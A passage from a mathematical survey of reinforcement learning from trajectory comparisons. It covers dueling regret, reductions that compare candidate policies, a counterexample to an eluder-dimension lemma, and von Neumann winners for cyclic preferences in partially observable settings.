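The lock with one click shows that the same is true of structured POMDPs. Its environment has a single state and a single observation, so it is one-step revealing with $\alpha=1$ and has no dynamics to learn. A learner that knows the utility also knows the code and needs no exploration, but a learner that has only comparisons of whole trajectories has to search through $A^H$ codes. Therefore, no bound polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$, $1/\alpha$, $1/\kappa$ and $1/\varepsilon$ can hold for arbitrary utilities. This follows from the example and is not a theorem in the paper.

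Limiting the evaluator to a few internal states does not make learning easy, since the lock needs only two. The lock becomes easy when the learner can check each part of the code before it needs the next. More frequent feedback helps less when the utility is a plain sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) finds, like the work on linear MDPs, that the number of segments does not affect the best possible regret when the evaluator reports numerical totals.

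Knowing in advance how the evaluator's state changes can also help. A reward machine is a finite set of internal states with rules for moving between them, and it determines the reward at each step. If the learner knows the rules and they are deterministic, it can track the internal state and treat the pair $(s_h,u_h)$ as visible. With $M$ internal states, it faces $SM$ states instead of exponentially many histories. The robot's owner can be calm after no crossings, calm after one, or annoyed, so $M=3$ and there are six states. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies machines with random transitions and initially unknown dynamics, and proves lower regret than for algorithms that ignore the machine's structure. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) treats the episodic case and also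 shows how to explore before the reward is known. Both papers assume rewards instead of comparisons.

The environment and the evaluator can also both have hidden states, as when the robot has only its light sensor and its owner still gets annoyed. In an appendix, Kausik and colleagues replace the transition counts of POR-UCRL with the likelihood test of OMLE. The dynamics then only need to satisfy the structural condition that Liu and colleagues introduced for reward-free OMLE, which well-conditioned PSRs satisfy. The bound is again the sum of a dynamics term and the same utility term. Kausik and colleagues still write the transitions as functions of a visible state, but this part of their proof uses only the total variation distance between trajectory distributions. It should therefore also work for the observations of a weakly revealing POMDP, provided that the owner's mood depends only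 on what the robot observes and does. This extension comes from substituting observations for states in their proof, and they do not state it as a theorem. The appendix also leaves out the regret of any extra exploration policies. When such policies are used, its result, like the theorem on P-OMLE, bounds only the total shortfall of the optimistic policies.

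## Regret when both compared policies count

A chat service may show each user two replies and ask which is better. If one reply always comes from an old model, half of what users read stays poor, however good the other model becomes. Dueling regret counts both. Kausik and colleagues use the version divided by two,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_D(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V^\star-\tfrac12\big(V^{\pi_t^1}+V^{\pi_t^2}\big)\Big),$$

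and argue that it suits deployed systems, whose users should be satisfied with both options. When a model trains on a finished dataset of comparisons, they consider sample complexity more important.

P2R and P-OMLE do poorly by this measure because they compare every new trajectory with the same reference. Suppose users of the two-room robot always see one run of the learner's policy and one run of a baseline that only waits. The baseline's value is 0.238 below the optimum, so it adds half of that, 0.119, to the dueling regret in every round. This adds up to about 1,190 over 10,000 rounds, even if the learner's policy is optimal throughout.

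Low dueling regret also implies that the learner has found a good policy. Neither policy's shortfall can be negative, so the ordinary regret of each sequence of policies is at most twice the dueling regret.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, call the same quantity pairwise (weak) regret. They assume visible states, with rewards and transitions that are smooth in a sense defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between state-action pairs. Their regret over $K$ rounds grows as

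$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}},$$

where $\beta>1$ is larger for smoother problems. For $\beta=3$ the exponent is 5/6, so a million rounds give 100,000 before constants, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt K$. The average shortfall of the two policies still tends to zero.

### Rewarding the difference

The two policies can be treated as a single agent that has a pair of states, chooses a pair of actions, and receives the utility difference $u(\tau)-u(\tau')$ as its reward. The evaluator's answer is then a noisy rating of this agent's behaviour, so any algorithm that learns from ratings can use it.

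The agent maximizes $V^{\pi^1}-V^{\pi^2}$, so it favors the best possible first policy and the worst possible second policy. Suppose the robot can choose between a policy that tries to finish in the kitchen, with value 0.74, and one that tries to finish in the workshop, with value 0.26.

| First policy | Second policy | Reward of the combined agent | Dueling regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 0 | 0 |
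| Kitchen | Workshop | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Workshop | Kitchen | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Workshop | Workshop | 0 | 0.48 |

The combined agent settles on the second row and loses about 2,400 over 10,000 rounds. The first row has no dueling regret, but the agent rates it no higher than the last row.

Kausik and colleagues prove that the dueling regret grows linearly whenever the policies don't all have the same value. If $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any policy, the combined agent's regret in one round is

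$$\big(V^\star-V^{\pi_t^1}\big)+\big(V^{\pi_t^2}-V_{\min}\big).$$

Both brackets are nonnegative, so an algorithm with sublinear regret must make both small on average. The second policy therefore approaches the worst one, and the dueling regret grows as $T(V^\star-V_{\min})/2$. A better base algorithm only makes the second policy approach the worst one sooner. The combined agent learns which policy is best, but its objective doesn't reward choosing that policy for both sides of the comparison.

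### Comparing only policies that may be optimal

The reduction that works changes how the learner chooses which two policies to compare. The learner keeps a confidence set of models $M$, each consisting of dynamics and a utility. Let $D_M(\pi,\pi')$ be the difference between the values of $\pi$ and $\pi'$ under $M$. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner lists the candidates, which are all policies that are optimal under at least one plausible model.
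2. Among all pairs of candidates, it picks the pair $(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)$ about which the plausible models disagree most. The disagreement is
$$w_t=\max_{M,M'}\big[D_M(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)-D_{M'}(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)\big].$$
3. It runs both policies for one episode, and the evaluator compares the trajectories.
4. It updates the confidence set, using both trajectories for the dynamics and the answer for the utility.

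Suppose the robot knows the dynamics, and knows that the utility is 1 for one final reading and 0 for the other, but not which reading has utility 1. The kitchen policy is best if bright readings are good, and the workshop policy is best if dark ones are. Always waiting has value 0.5 either way, so it isn't a candidate. The kitchen policy's value minus the workshop policy's is +0.48 if bright readings are good and −0.48 if dark ones are, so the robot plays this pair. With P-OMLE's likelihood test and a margin of 10, it rules out the wrong utility after about 35 rounds, with a total dueling regret of about 8. From then on, the kitchen policy is the only candidate, and the robot plays it twice in each round.

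Both rules for choosing the pair are necessary. The learner could keep playing bad policies because they are informative if it were not restricted to candidates. Without the preference for uncertain pairs, it could compare the same suboptimal candidate with itself in every round and never find out that another is better.

The proof first shows that $w_t$ bounds the dueling regret of round $t$. For each policy $\pi_t^i$ in the pair there is a plausible model $M_i$ under which it is optimal, so $D_{M_i}(\pi^\star,\pi_t^i)\le0$. With $M^\star$ as the true model,

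$$V^\star-V^{\pi_t^i}=D_{M^\star}(\pi^\star,\pi_t^i)\;\le\;D_{M^\star}(\pi^\star,\pi_t^i)-D_{M_i}(\pi^\star,\pi_t^i)\;\le\;w_t .$$

The last step holds because $\pi^\star$ is a candidate as long as $M^\star$ is plausible. The learner could therefore have played $\pi^\star$ against $\pi_t^i$, but it chose a pair with at least as much disagreement.

The argument also requires the disagreements to add up slowly, which Kausik and colleagues assume through two conditions on the confidence sets. First, with high probability, the true model must stay plausible in every round. Second, for any choice of one plausible model per round, the total error in the values of the policies played must be at most $C_P$ from wrong dynamics and at most $C_F$ from wrong utilities. These bounds must hold for arbitrary sequences of policies, because the reduction doesn't choose its policies optimistically.

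Under this assumption, Theorem 3 of the paper states that

$$\mathrm{Regret}_D(T)=\tilde O\big(C_P+\bar C_F\big),$$

where $\bar C_F$ is the utility bound for the class $\bar{\mathcal F}$ of differences $f(\tau)-f(\tau')$. The proof splits each disagreement as in the analysis of P-OMLE, into errors in the dynamics and an error in the utility on real trajectories. The dynamics errors of the two policies are bounded separately, so playing two policies instead of one changes this term only by a constant factor.

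### The linear case

The reduction generalizes an algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues for utilities linear in $d$ known trajectory features. In this case the disagreement about a pair has an explicit form. Let $\hat\phi_t(\pi)$ be the expected features of policy $\pi$ under the estimated dynamics, and let the matrix $\Sigma_t$ summarize the feature differences of earlier pairs. Up to constants, the dueling regret of a round is at most

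$$\gamma_t\,\big\|\hat\phi_t(\pi_t^1)-\hat\phi_t(\pi_t^2)\big\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}+\hat B_t(\pi_t^1)+\hat B_t(\pi_t^2),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the width of the confidence set for the utility and $\hat B_t$ measures how uncertain the dynamics are under a policy. If the only feature is whether the log ends bright, then after $n$ duels between the kitchen and workshop policies the norm is about $1/\sqrt n$, and its sum over $T$ rounds is about $2\sqrt T$. With $d$ features the sum is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms.

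REGIME later used the same kind of norm to select pairs of policies, but it searched over all policies because it didn't count regret while exploring.

Kausik and colleagues also prove a version of their reduction that uses bonuses instead of confidence sets. It keeps a single estimated model and adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated value difference. A policy remains a candidate if no other policy beats it by more than the bonus for that pair, and the learner plays the pair of candidates with the largest bonus.

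### Errors that cancel in a comparison

For utilities that aren't linear, Theorem 3 leaves open how much harder the class of differences is than the original class. Lemma 2 of Kausik and colleagues gives the answer

$$\dim_E(\bar{\mathcal F},\varepsilon)\le 9\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon/2).$$

The printed proof relies on the inequality $a^2+b^2\le2(a+b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the errors that the two trajectories contribute to the difference in utility. The inequality fails when $a$ and $b$ largely cancel. For example, $a=1$ and $b=-1$ gives $2\le0$. A utility that is 10 too high on both trajectories still predicts their difference correctly, so a small error in the difference doesn't imply small errors on each trajectory.

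The lemma itself also fails. For a counterexample, take trajectories $\tau_0,\dots,\tau_n$ and utilities $f_1,\dots,f_n$, where $f_i$ equals $10i+1$ on $\tau_i$ and $10i$ on all others. Any two of these utilities differ by at least 9 on every trajectory, and the difference is nearly the same on all of them. If two utilities are close enough on two trajectories to count as agreeing, they can't be far enough apart on a third to count as disagreeing, so the eluder dimension is 2 for $\varepsilon\le1$.

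Taking differences removes the large constants. The utility difference between $\tau_k$ and $\tau_0$ is 1 under $f_k$ and 0 under every other utility, so comparing them shows only whether $f_k$ is the true utility. The eluder dimension of the differences is therefore at least $n-1$. For $n=1{,}000$, that is at least 999, whereas the lemma would imply at most 18.

Theorem 3 doesn't use the lemma, but three corollaries do. One of them, Corollary 1, applies the reduction with the confidence sets of POR-UCRL in environments with visible states. It gives a dueling regret of

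$$\tilde O\Big(\big(pS\sqrt{HA}+\textstyle\sum_h\sqrt{d_{E,h}\,d_{C,h}}\big)\sqrt T\Big),$$

the same as the paper's bound for ratings. The corollary can be repaired by letting $d_{E,h}$ stand for the eluder dimension of the difference class. For utilities linear in $d$ features nothing is lost, because the differences are linear in the same number of features and both dimensions are of order $d$, up to logarithms.

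### Extension to one-step revealing POMDPs

In an appendix, Kausik and colleagues replace the transition counts with OMLE's likelihood test. Corollary 6 then bounds the dueling regret by

$$\tilde O\Big(\big(p\sqrt{d_P\,c_P}+\textstyle\sum_h\sqrt{d_{E,h}\,d_{C,h}}\big)\sqrt T\Big),$$

where $c_P$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate dynamics, counted up to a small error. The dimension $d_P$ measures how many policies in a row can reveal an error in the predicted trajectory distribution that earlier policies did not show. Like Corollary 1, this result needs the repaired eluder dimension. It is also written for visible states, and it doesn't say how large $d_P$ is in any class of POMDPs.

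The appendix mentions a second route for classes that satisfy the structural condition of reward-free OMLE and need only one exploration policy. This route uses reward-free OMLE's guarantee that the learned model is accurate. But reward-free OMLE explores for every reward function, while the reduction runs only candidates for the unknown utility, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the reduction.

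For one-step weakly revealing POMDPs, a more direct argument is to check the assumption of Theorem 3 for OMLE's confidence sets.

- **The true model stays plausible.** The likelihood margin ensures this even if each policy depends on earlier data, so it doesn't matter that the policies come from duels.
- **Plausible models fit the past.** Both trajectories of each duel enter the likelihood. Every plausible model therefore has a small total squared error, in total variation, on the policies of all earlier duels.
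- **Future errors are limited.** Liu and colleagues bound the sum of these errors with vectors in $S$ dimensions, and their argument doesn't appear to require the policy to be optimal for the model. It can be applied once to the first policy of every pair and once to the second.

With an additive utility of observations and actions, scored between 0 and 1 per step, and one comparison per pair, this gives a dueling regret of order

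$$\left(\frac{S^2AO}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{S^2A+SO}\;\mathrm{poly}(H)+\frac{HOA}{\kappa}\right)\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms. P-OMLE's ordinary regret has the same form, so in this class counting both policies costs at most a constant factor.

This bound is derived here and does not appear as a theorem in any of the papers. Liu and colleagues state their result for the policies that OMLE chooses, so a full proof would have to restate it for arbitrary policies and replace states with observations throughout the reduction. As with P-OMLE, the evaluator must judge only what appears in the log.

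The bound may be pessimistic about $\kappa$ because the theorem uses the smallest slope over all possible utility differences. As the candidates improve, both trajectories come from good policies, so large differences should become rarer than with a fixed poor reference.

The $\sqrt T$ rate can't be improved in general. A learner that observes rewards could simulate the evaluator and run the reduction, using two episodes per round. Its ordinary regret would then be exactly twice the dueling regret, so the lower bounds of Chen and colleagues also apply to dueling regret if the reward in the hard problem is a fixed function of the trajectory.

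### When exploration needs policies of its own

In multi-step revealing POMDPs, the policies that provide information may perform poorly. For example, the robot described earlier can use its sensor only after switching on a lamp, which forfeits the reward for that episode. If this is true under every plausible model, no policy that uses the lamp is a candidate, and the reduction never switches it on. The learner then has only the information from candidate policies, which may show only whether a whole sequence of actions succeeded. Finding the right sequence can take exponentially many rounds, as in the combination lock.

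The learner could add exploration policies to each round, as OMLE does. Theorem 3 would still bound the regret of the two compared policies, but not the regret of the added ones. In the two-step version for the robot, exploring for two policies instead of one doubles the loss from exploration to about 1.43 per round, no matter how good the compared policies become.

Kausik and colleagues acknowledge that the second route doesn't work for dueling regret when there is more than one exploration policy, and recommend Corollary 6 for such classes. That corollary runs only the compared policies, so it avoids the extra loss, but its bound can be too large to be useful. For multi-step revealing POMDPs, the lower bound of Chen and colleagues rules out polynomial regret bounds that grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, whereas Corollary 6 gives a bound that grows as $\sqrt T$. Together with the simulation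 argument, these two results imply that $d_P$ can't be polynomial for all of these POMDPs, a conclusion that neither paper states.

Whether the extra episodes matter depends on who experiences them. If the robot explores in an empty building and users see only the compared runs, the dueling regret as defined doesn't include exploration. The likelihood test can still use the exploration data, and an argument like the one for one-step POMDPs suggests that the regret of the compared pairs again grows as $\sqrt T$. This rate requires the generalized eluder-type condition to hold for the policies that the reduction selects.

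If every episode counts, the learner can explore with P-OMLE first and then commit, as with ordinary regret. After exploring, it plays the policy it has found in both positions. The total loss again grows as $T^{2/3}$, which matches the exponent in the lower bound.

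## Preferences that no utility function explains

If an evaluator's answers come from a utility through an increasing link function, they can't form a cycle. If $\tau_1$ beats $\tau_2$ at least half the time and $\tau_2$ beats $\tau_3$ at least half the time, then $\tau_1$ beats $\tau_3$ at least half the time. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments in which people's choices violated this rule, and they study learning without assuming it.

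Cycles can arise even when every person is consistent. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on training language models, attributes them partly to pooling the answers of different groups of users. Suppose three users rank three robot trajectories from best to worst as $A, B, C$; $B, C, A$; and $C, A, B$. If a user chosen uniformly at random answers each comparison, $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$, and $C$ beats $A$, each with probability 2/3. A utility function would need $u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$, which is impossible.

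Random outcomes can also produce preference cycles, as in the earlier example of three logs with uncertain utilities. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the same numbers, up to scale, for the random outcomes of three policies. Its evaluator ranks single outcomes consistently, and only the preferences between policies form a cycle.

### The von Neumann winner

Let $M(\tau,\tau')$ be the probability that the evaluator prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$. Wang and colleagues allow any such function, so the only restriction is $M(\tau,\tau')+M(\tau',\tau)=1$. Let $W(\pi,\pi')$ be the average of $M(\tau,\tau')$ when policy $\pi$ produces $\tau$ and policy $\pi'$ independently produces $\tau'$. A von Neumann winner is a policy $\pi^\star$ that wins at least half the time against every opponent:

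$$W(\pi^\star,\pi)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Equivalently, $(\pi^\star,\pi^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the first player's payoff is $W$. Neither player can gain by switching to another policy. A winner always exists if policies may randomize. In the three-user example, the winner picks $A$, $B$ or $C$ with equal probability.

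| Policy | Wins against $A$ | Wins against $B$ | Wins against $C$ | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $A$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always $B$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always $C$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Uniform mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The duality gap in the last column measures how far a policy is from being a winner. For a pair of policies it is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\max_{\pi}W(\pi,\pi_2)-\min_{\pi}W(\pi_1,\pi).$$

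If both policies are $\pi$, the gap equals $2\max_{\pi'}W(\pi',\pi)-1$. The best opponent of "always $A$" is $C$, which wins with probability 2/3, so the gap is 1/3. A policy is an $\varepsilon$-approximate winner if its gap is at most $\varepsilon$, so no opponent beats it with probability above $1/2+\varepsilon/2$.

The mixture isn't always uniform. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the formula for a cycle of three options: each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If $A$ beats $B$ with probability 0.9, while $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$ with probability 0.6, the winner plays $C$ two thirds of the time and $A$ and $B$ one sixth each. It plays $C$ often because $C$ beats $A$, the option that wins by the largest margin.

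Social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery. Researchers have also adopted it as a goal for training language models, for instance in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) proposes an alternative, the Blackwell winner, which uses separate comparisons on several criteria. The paper reports that the Blackwell winner did better than the von Neumann winner in a user study on autonomous driving.

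When a utility does exist and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest utility. With random transitions the two can differ, because the von Neumann winner depends on how often a policy wins comparisons and not on the margin. In the earlier example by Xu and colleagues, the safe policy has a tenth of the risky one's value but wins most comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner.

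### A game between two copies of the environment

Wang and colleagues find a winner by turning the problem into a game between two players, each acting in an independent copy of the environment. At the end of the episode, the first player receives $M(\tau,\tau')$ and the second receives $1-M(\tau,\tau')$. Each player's policy may depend only on the history of that player's own copy. Otherwise, a player who saw the opponent heading for $A$ could respond with $C$, and the equilibrium would not correspond to a policy for the original problem. Under this restriction, both policies in any equilibrium are von Neumann winners (Proposition 11).

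The learner trains both players, so it sees both trajectories and can use all the data. It still has to compute the equilibrium of a game whose dynamics and payoffs are unknown. Wang and colleagues give one method for preferences about final states and another for preferences about whole trajectories.

### Preferences over final states

In some tasks, the evaluator looks only at how an episode ends, such as whether a robot has left the kitchen clean. If the states are also visible, the learner can use algorithms for adversarial Markov decision processes, where the transitions stay the same but an adversary chooses the rewards for each episode after the learner chooses its policy. The learner's regret is the difference between its total reward and that of the best fixed Markov policy, which chooses actions using only the current state and step.

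The learner runs one such algorithm in each copy for $K$ rounds. In each round, the evaluator compares the two final states. The first algorithm receives the answer, 1 or 0, as its reward, and the second receives the opposite. Each algorithm treats the other as the adversary.

Theorem 12 of Wang and colleagues assumes that each algorithm's regret is at most $\beta K^{1-c}$ for some $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $\bar\pi^1$ and $\bar\pi^2$ be the uniform mixtures of the policies that the two algorithms played. Low regret for the first algorithm means that no fixed policy would have done much better against $\bar\pi^2$, and low regret for the second means that none would have done much better against $\bar\pi^1$. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards the algorithms actually received and gives

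$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi^1,\bar\pi^2)\le\frac{2\beta}{K^c}.$$

By symmetry, the gap of $\bar\pi^1$ played against itself is at most twice this. The learner therefore finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate winner after $K=(4\beta/\varepsilon)^{1/c}$ rounds, each with two episodes and one comparison.

For finite environments, a known algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^3K}$, which gives $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds up to logarithmic factors. For linear MDPs with $d$ features, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm with regret $dH^2K^{6/7}$, which gives $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ rounds. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of rounds by 128 in the linear case, compared with 4 in the finite case.

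The output is a mixture of $K$ policies. In finite environments, the learner can replace it with a single Markov policy by running the mixture for more episodes and copying how often the mixture takes each action in each state. The printed lemma gives a figure of about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ extra episodes, but its proof requires $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$.

#### Why hidden states break this route

The proof compares each algorithm only with Markov policies. This is enough when states are visible, because any distribution over final states that a policy with memory can produce can also be produced by some Markov policy. In a POMDP, the learner could give the algorithm observations in place of states, but policies with memory can then do better than any policy the algorithm searches over.

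The two-room robot shows the resulting loss. Suppose the evaluator always prefers a log that ends bright to one that ends dark, and otherwise chooses at random. A policy that ends bright with probability $p$ then wins a fraction $\frac12+\frac{p-q}2$ of comparisons against a policy that ends bright with probability $q$. The best policy that uses only the current reading ends bright with probability $q=0.68$, and the best policy with memory does so with probability $p\approx0.738$. The memoryless policy's duality gap is therefore about 0.058, even if its regret against other memoryless policies is zero.

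Treating the whole history as the state makes the argument valid again, but the number of states becomes exponential in $H$, and the bound grows with the square of that number. Extending the argument to POMDPs would instead need an algorithm that handles both hidden states and changing rewards.

Results on partially observable Markov games, in which several players act in an environment with hidden states, show that this can be hard. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* constructs games with $S$, $A$, $O$ and $H$ of order $L$ in which a learner loses an amount of order $\min\{2^L,k\}$ over $k$ episodes. The opponent follows a fixed policy that the learner knows, but the learner never sees the opponent's observations. With two copies, the learner sees both logs and neither player affects the other's environment, so this result does not rule out a method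 for that case.

### OMLE for equilibria

The same paper has a positive result for a learner that controls all the players. Its algorithm, OMLE-Equilibrium, keeps OMLE's likelihood test. For every combination of deterministic policies and every player, it computes the highest value that any model passing the test gives that player. It then treats these values as the payoffs of an ordinary game, computes an equilibrium, plays it for one episode and updates the set of models. In one-step weakly revealing games, the players' total incentive to deviate over $k$ episodes grows as $\sqrt k$. Only the players' joint observations have to be revealing, so no single player needs enough information to distinguish the states.

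Wang and colleagues adapt this method to preferences. Their learner starts with a class $\Theta$ of dynamics and a class $\mathcal M$ of preference functions, each containing the true one. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner chooses a policy $\bar\pi^t$, a plausible preference function and a plausible model for which the policy's worst-case win probability is highest.
2. It chooses a challenger $\underline\pi^t$, again with a plausible preference function and model, so that $\bar\pi^t$ wins as rarely as possible.
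3. It runs both policies once, and the evaluator compares the two trajectories.
4. It runs the exploration policies for both $\bar\pi^t$ and $\underline\pi^t$, and then applies the likelihood tests to the dynamics and the preferences.

After $T$ rounds, it outputs the uniform mixture of $\bar\pi^1,\dots,\bar\pi^T$.

Every policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so its worst-case win probability is at most 1/2, and only a von Neumann winner reaches 1/2. The optimistic first step therefore selects a policy that is a von Neumann winner under at least one plausible explanation of the data. In the three-user example, the learner may begin with $A$, because $A$ could still beat everything. If it compares $A$ with $B$ first, it eventually finds that $A$ beats $B$. $C$ might still beat $A$, and further comparisons confirm that it does. The learner has to keep testing pairs until only policies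 close to the uniform mixture remain plausible winners.

#### Theorem 13

The proof bounds how much $\bar\pi^t$ can lose to its strongest opponent. Let $\bar W^t$ and $\underline W^t$ be the win probabilities under the explanations chosen in the first and second steps. The first explanation gives $\bar\pi^t$ at least 1/2 against the challenger, and the second gives it no more than its true worst case. Therefore

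$$\tfrac12-\min_{\pi}W(\bar\pi^t,\pi)\;\le\;\bar W^t(\bar\pi^t,\underline\pi^t)-\underline W^t(\bar\pi^t,\underline\pi^t).$$

The right-hand side is the difference between two plausible explanations' predictions for a pair of policies that the learner runs. As in the analysis of P-OMLE, this difference splits into errors in the dynamics and an error in the preferences on real trajectories.

If the environment satisfies the generalized eluder-type condition, then with high probability the output's duality gap is at most

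$$\frac{4\,\xi(d_\Theta,T,c\beta_\Theta,|\Pi_{\exp}|)}{T}+c\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathcal M}\,\beta_{\mathcal M}}{T}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $d_{\mathcal M}$ is the eluder dimension of $\mathcal M$ at scale $1/T$, and $\beta_{\mathcal M}$ is of order $\ln(|\mathcal M|T/\delta)$. The printed theorem again uses $|\mathcal M|$ instead of $|\Theta|$ in the margin for the dynamics. With the usual square-root form of $\xi$, Wang and colleagues obtain

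$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\Theta|\Pi_{\exp}|\ln|\Theta|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d_{\mathcal M}\ln|\mathcal M|}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

This sample complexity counts rounds, and therefore comparisons. Each round takes two compared episodes and up to $2|\Pi_{\exp}|$ exploratory ones, so the number of episodes is larger by a factor of order $|\Pi_{\exp}|$.

Wang and colleagues state that the theorem covers observable and decodable POMDPs, for which Liu and colleagues proved the condition. The table gives the numbers of rounds up to logarithms and powers of $H$. The dynamics terms are the same as for P-OMLE, and $N=S^2A+SO$. These explicit forms come from substitution and are not theorems in either paper.

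| Class | Rounds |
|---|---|
| One-step $\alpha$-observable | $S^6A^4N/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)+d_{\mathcal M}\ln\lvert\mathcal M\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| $m$-step decodable, rank $r$ | $r^2A^{3m+4}N/\varepsilon^2+d_{\mathcal M}\ln\lvert\mathcal M\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

The substitution also replaces states with observations in the definition of $M$, as in the utility-based results.

### One shared model instead of a joint one

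A more direct approach would treat the two copies as a single large environment and apply the theorem on partially observable games to it, but this would require many more samples. The joint environment has $S^2$ states, the pairs $(s,s')$, and its emission matrix is the Kronecker product $\mathbb O_h\otimes\mathbb O_h$, with entries $\mathbb O_h(o\mid s)\,\mathbb O_h(o'\mid s')$. The singular values of a Kronecker product are the products of the factors' singular values, so if the smallest singular value of $\mathbb O_h$ is $\alpha$, that of the joint matrix is $\alpha^2$.

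For two copies of the robot, the joint matrix has singular values 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36. The second robot's readings contain no information about the first robot's room, so the learner has to distinguish more states without better evidence about any of them. In an ordinary game, two players may observe the same hidden state, and the second player's readings can help identify it.

The theorem on games doesn't specify its polynomial, but the earlier bound for ordinary OMLE shows how much squaring $\alpha$ could matter. That bound grows as $1/\alpha^4$, which becomes $1/\alpha^8$ when $\alpha^2$ replaces $\alpha$ in the joint environment.

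| Sensor accuracy | $\alpha$ | $\alpha^2$ | $1/\alpha^4$ | $1/\alpha^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 7.7 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 625 | 390,000 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 6.25 million | 39 trillion |

The numbers of states, actions and observations are also squared. For the usual sensor and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the whole bound rises from about 2.4 million to about 31 billion, ignoring constants and powers of $H$.

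Wang and colleagues avoid this cost because their learner knows that the copies are identical and independent. It fits one model of the original POMDP to single trajectories from both players. The probability of a pair of trajectories is the product of their separate probabilities, and the total variation distance between two products is at most the sum of the distances between their factors:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi}_{\theta}\otimes\mathbb P^{\pi'}_{\theta},\;\mathbb P^{\pi}_{\theta^\star}\otimes\mathbb P^{\pi'}_{\theta^\star}\big)\le\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi}_{\theta},\mathbb P^{\pi}_{\theta^\star}\big)+\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi'}_{\theta},\mathbb P^{\pi'}_{\theta^\star}\big).$$

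The two players' errors add, each with the original constant $\alpha$. The calculation of $\alpha^2$ follows from the definition of weakly revealing games, but neither paper includes it.

### The cost of arbitrary preferences

Theorem 13 contains neither $\kappa$ nor the factor $H^2$ from the P-OMLE bound, because the learner never converts win probabilities into utilities. The problem isn't easier overall, though, because the learner now has to consider functions of two trajectories, and there can be far more of these than functions of one. The table shows how many unknown numbers there are in each of three preference classes, for the robot and for the larger problem with ten observations, ten actions and ten steps.

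| What $M(\tau,\tau')$ can depend on | Unknown numbers | Robot | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last observation of each trajectory | $O(O-1)/2$ | 1 | 45 |
| Products of one feature from each trajectory, with $d=HOA$ features | $d(d-1)/2$ | 120 | 499,500 |
| Anything in the two trajectories | $n(n-1)/2$ with $n=(OA)^H$ | 32,640 | $5\times10^{39}$ |

Both $d_{\mathcal M}$ and $\ln|\mathcal M|$ are roughly proportional to these numbers, so the preference term grows as the square of these numbers. In the second row, it grows as $d^4$, compared with $d^2$ for a utility linear in $d$ features.

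The eluder dimension can also reintroduce the slope constant. If the preferences come from a linear utility and a smooth link, *Human-in-the-loop* bounds the eluder dimension of the preference class by order $d\rho^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. For the logistic link and utility differences of up to 5, $\rho^2$ is about 1,400.

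General preferences cover an evaluator who sees the hidden states. The probability that such an evaluator prefers one log to another is a valid preference function $M$, even when no utility of the logs can explain it. If $\mathcal M$ contains this function, Theorem 13 applies, and its guarantee holds despite the bias that affects P2R and P-OMLE. This follows from the definitions and is not a result of Wang and colleagues. The learner still finds the policy that wins most reliably, which may not have the highest expected utility.

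### What earlier regret bounds measure

*Human-in-the-loop* had already studied general preferences when states are visible. Its algorithm, PbOP, fits the transitions and the preference function by least squares. Like the reduction for dueling regret, it then compares the two most informative policies among those that may be near-optimal. Its regret over $K$ rounds grows as $\sqrt K$, times a polynomial in $H$ and in the complexity of the two function classes. The complexity of the transitions depends on predictions of the next state from the current state and action, so the result doesn't extend directly to hidden states.

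The paper assumes that some policy $\pi^\star$ wins at least half the time against every other. As Wang and colleagues point out, this always holds when policies may randomize, since $\pi^\star$ is then a von Neumann winner. The regret, however, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\big(W(\pi^\star,\pi_k^1)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(W(\pi^\star,\pi_k^2)-\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

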